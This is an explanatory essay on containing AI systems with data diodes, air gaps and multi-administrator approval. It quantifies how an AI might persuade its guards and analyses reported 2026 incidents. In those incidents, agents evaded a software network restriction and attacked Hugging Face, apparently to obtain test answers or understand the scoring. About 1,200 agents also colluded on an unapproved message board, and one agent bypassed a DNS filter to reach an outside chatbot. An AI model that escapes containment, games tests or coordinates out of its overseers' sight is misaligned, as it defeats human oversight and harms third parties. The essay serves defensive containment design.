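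Greater intelligence does not help against the pad. Suppose the message is the vehicle count 19 and the secret key is 45. The sender adds them and transmits 64. If counting restarts at zero after 99, the same 64 could equally be a count of 20 with a key of 44, or any other count from 0 to 99 with its own matching key. AIvan cannot calculate the count because 64 contains no information about it. But anyone who photographs the list of keys can read the message immediately.

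Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat the people around a safeguard as side channels that an AI might use to bypass it. They argue that persuasion "is not assured" and that each attempt risks exposing the AI. They recommend requiring several people to approve important actions. Guillotine includes a strong version of this, in which five of seven administrators must agree to relax the AI's isolation but only three to tighten it.

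If an AI has probability p of persuading each administrator, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading at least five is

21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

At p = 0.2, this is about 0.5%, compared with 20% for a single guard. At p = 0.5, it is about 23%, but at p = 0.8 it is 85%, slightly worse than the 80% for a single guard. The voting rule is safer than a single guard only if p is below about 0.74. The decisions are also unlikely to be independent, since an argument that convinces one administrator may convince colleagues with the same training. Even so, an AI that approaches seven people gives each of them a chance to report it.

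A published reply argues that the RAND report underestimates the difficulty. Human attackers have already defeated several of the safeguards described in the report as promising. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and people can be tricked into giving up encryption keys or opening a shielded room. The reply also notes that an AI may need very little bandwidth to do harm.

These examples do not refute the claim about physical limits. Stuxnet crossed on removable media, which was a failure of practice and broke no law of physics. But every real site depends on practices as well as hardware, so the examples are a good reason not to assume that a site is secure because its fibre is.

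The reply's objections about time and scale seem harder to answer. Repeatedly testing and improving safeguards could take years, and AI might advance too fast for that. A technician can fit one diode in a day, but protecting a country's power stations, water supplies, weapons and vehicles would be a vast undertaking. The reply still describes the proposals on persuasion as the report's strongest part and accepts that the general approach might work against some threats.

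### The incidents of July and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally prevent this, so that the test would show the models' full ability. A software restriction on the test machines' network access failed, and OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) reached the internet. OpenAI concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

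METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 agents joined the attack.

A different software restriction failed during an OpenAI training run. An agent got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, dates this to 20 September and says that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools.

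Neither incident involved a sensor. If the agents had been reading a LiDAR feed through a diode, they could still have left through the same network connections. The LiDAR unit would have been one of the few devices they could not reach.

### Would a diode have stopped the July breach?

Dutta, a product marketing manager at the diode maker OPSWAT, argues in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that a design based on diodes would have blocked the attack at every stage. The article reports no test of the design.

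The remedy is to run the AI in a closed environment with no physical route to the internet. A diode would bring in approved software and data, and nothing could leave over that link. If there were no other connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face over the network. The argument is sound in this respect, because the restriction that failed was software.

But most of the protection in this design comes from removing every other connection. An air gap would have blocked the same route. Compared with an air gap, the diode makes the closed environment easier to use, because new material can arrive without somebody carrying in a disk.

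Whether OpenAI could have run its test that way depends on what the test needed. Agents that write and run software often find partway through that they need another package. In a closed environment they can't download it, so staff have to predict what the agents will need and copy it in beforehand. That may be feasible for a fixed set of exercises with known flaws. It would be much harder for work that depends on live websites, which agents can't use without sending requests.

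The model would also have to run inside the closed environment. If the agents' tools were inside but the model ran in an ordinary data centre, every action would need two-way communication between the model and the tools, and that connection would then be the boundary to defend.

The researchers would also need to get the results out. They could add an outgoing diode, but it would form a loop if anyone used the results to decide what to send in. An agent might report that a test had failed because a package was missing, and an engineer might supply it the next morning. This is slower than an internet connection and gives the engineer a chance to refuse, but it is still two-way communication. The researchers could limit it by exporting only a score and choosing all the incoming material before the test starts.

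Dutta also recommends keeping the original test answers in a protected area and sending only approved copies to the AI environment. A diode would prevent the AI from altering the originals, but the AI could still read any answers included in the copies. Leaving the answers out of the copies would prevent that, with or without a diode. OpenAI could not have protected Hugging Face's database with a diode, because the database belonged to another company and that company's public service has to both accept requests and send replies.

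Dutta says that the models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test and took answers from its database, but METR thought that the attack was mainly aimed at understanding how the scoring program worked. The motive makes no difference to the network boundary, but it affects whether hiding the answers would have removed the reason for the attack. If METR is right, the agents might still have gone looking for the scoring program.

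A diode at the edge of the closed environment would also not have blocked the agents' unapproved message board if the board was inside. Keeping 1,200 agents apart would require barriers between them, which Dutta's design does not describe.

The September query is a simpler case. A diode that only let data into the training environment would have blocked it, because the agent had to send its question out to the chatbot. A diode that only let data out would have let the question through and blocked the answer. That might have made the chatbot useless to the agent, but it would not have stopped an attack that needs no reply, such as the Slammer worm, which fit in a single packet.
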